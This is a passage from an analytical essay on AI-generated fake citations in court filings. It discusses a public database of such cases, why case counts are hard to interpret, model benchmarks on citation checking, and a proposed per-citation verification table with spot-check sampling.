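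Asking for evidence worked better in one case before the same court. McCarthy Tétrault's *Verify and Disclose AI Use Requirements from the Federal Court* describes an immigration lawyer whose filing cited authorities that the court could not find, including two cases that did not exist. The court told him several times to supply copies. He disclosed only after the last request that he had used an AI research tool and had not verified its citations.

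Florida's new rule makes a proper test possible. Researchers could check every citation in a sample of filings from before and after 15 June, and do the same in a state whose rules did not change.

### What the count of court cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started a public database of these cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*, in April 2025. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations. Charlotin does not try to count all the fake citations in court filings.

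The database had 1,333 entries in April 2026, up from around 90 a year earlier (Mukunda, 2026, *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*). By 23 November it had 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most of the US cases involve people without a lawyer.

It is tempting to conclude that the courts' rules have failed, but the number of cases depends on three things:

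**cases = filings written with AI × share with invented material × share that courts catch and report**

With made-up figures, the count can rise sixfold while the error rate halves:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Share with invented material | 2% | 1% |
| Share caught and reported | 10% | 30% |
| **Cases in the database** | **20** | **120** |

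Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. The exact level is uncertain, since one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that the share of federal civil cases with a litigant who had no lawyer, excluding cases brought by prisoners, rose from a long-run average of 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year.

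Detection has probably also improved. Judges have begun to criticise lawyers who fail to report fake citations in their opponents' filings, according to an ABA Journal article that Currier reposted. Charlotin relies partly on referrals, and the publicity around his database has probably brought him more.

The latest figures show a decline instead. Charlotin recorded 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. He largely credits better AI models. However, the counts for recent quarters are probably incomplete, because some decisions are added late. Subtracting all four quarters from the total leaves 944 cases from before 2026, so the database now has about 1,400 from before April. It had 1,333 in all on 23 April, so Charlotin has added dozens of older decisions since then.

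Models have not improved steadily, either. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gave the same legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, had a hallucination rate of 6.57%, significantly worse than some earlier versions. Newer models may do better. Even if the fall in cases is real, it can't show the courts' rules are working, for the same reason the earlier rise couldn't show they had failed.

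### A table that someone else can check

A certificate records a promise, much like the hospital records that listed two nurses for nearly every dose. A firm could instead require a table with one row for each citation, where the checker copies the passage the filing relies on from the source and notes whether it supports the statement.

The *Soundview* citation makes a good example. The motion quoted the decision on the danger that assets would disappear. The correction appears to replace the quotation with a paraphrase, and it cites a different volume and different pages. If someone had filled in a row before the filing, it might have looked like this (turned on its side to fit the page):

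| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement in the draft | A quotation that begins "The irreparable harm here is the risk" |
| Citation in the draft | *Soundview*, volume 503, page 589 |
| Source opened | *Soundview*, volume 543, page 78 (2016), with a link to the copy in a legal database |
| Passage relied on | Pages 117 and 119–20, copied with the sentences around them |
| Does it support the statement? | It supports the point, but the quotation does not match |
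| Action | Correct the reference and replace the quotation with a paraphrase |

The checker discovers the error at the fourth line, when they have to copy the quoted sentence from the decision and can't find it.

Liu and colleagues give a useful list of the errors such a table needs to catch. They planted five types of error in excerpts from legal briefs, most written before AI was widely used, and had GPT-5 look for the errors with access to legal databases and the web.

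| Planted error | GPT-5's catch rate | What a person filling in the table would see |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% | There is nothing to open |
| The reference leads to another case | 97.1% | The name on the page is wrong |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% | The passage is not on that page |
| The quotation is wrong | 82.6% | The copied passage has different words |
| The case does not support the claim | 84.0% | The mismatch, but only with careful reading |

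GPT-5 missed most of the wrong page numbers because free databases often leave out the official page numbers. Many of Sullivan & Cromwell's corrections were to page numbers, so an AI checker with the same sources would probably have missed many of them. A lawyer with a paid database could catch more of them.

The last row of the table is the hardest for people too. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer whose opponents said a brief contained invented quotations. The lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the wrong descriptions of the cases. A checker who compared only quotations would have passed the new version.

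Some errors would not show up in any row of the table. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, points out that AI-written briefs sometimes rely on decisions that a later court has set aside, or concede a point the client did not need to give up. A column for each cited decision's current status would deal with the first problem. Catching the second takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case, and so does noticing that the brief leaves out an important decision favoring the other side. The table would also have needed to cover statutes to catch the false claim about relief without notice.

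The link must lead to a court or a legal database, and the copy of the opinion must not come from the AI. When the judge in *Mata* questioned the fake cases, the lawyers submitted what they said were the opinions, but ChatGPT had written those too. An article in the National Law Review proposes that courts require a link for every citation in an electronic filing, which would mainly expose invented cases.

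A firm could refuse to file anything until the table is complete, but a complete table can still be wrong, as can even the signed record in the accounting protocol. A second person therefore needs to open some of the sources. If a motion has 50 citations and five of the rows are false, someone who checks 10 rows at random has a 69% chance of picking at least one false row. Checking 20 raises the chance to 93%. At five minutes a row, 10 rows take 50 minutes, which is feasible even for an emergency motion. If one row turns out to be false, the firm should check them all before it files.
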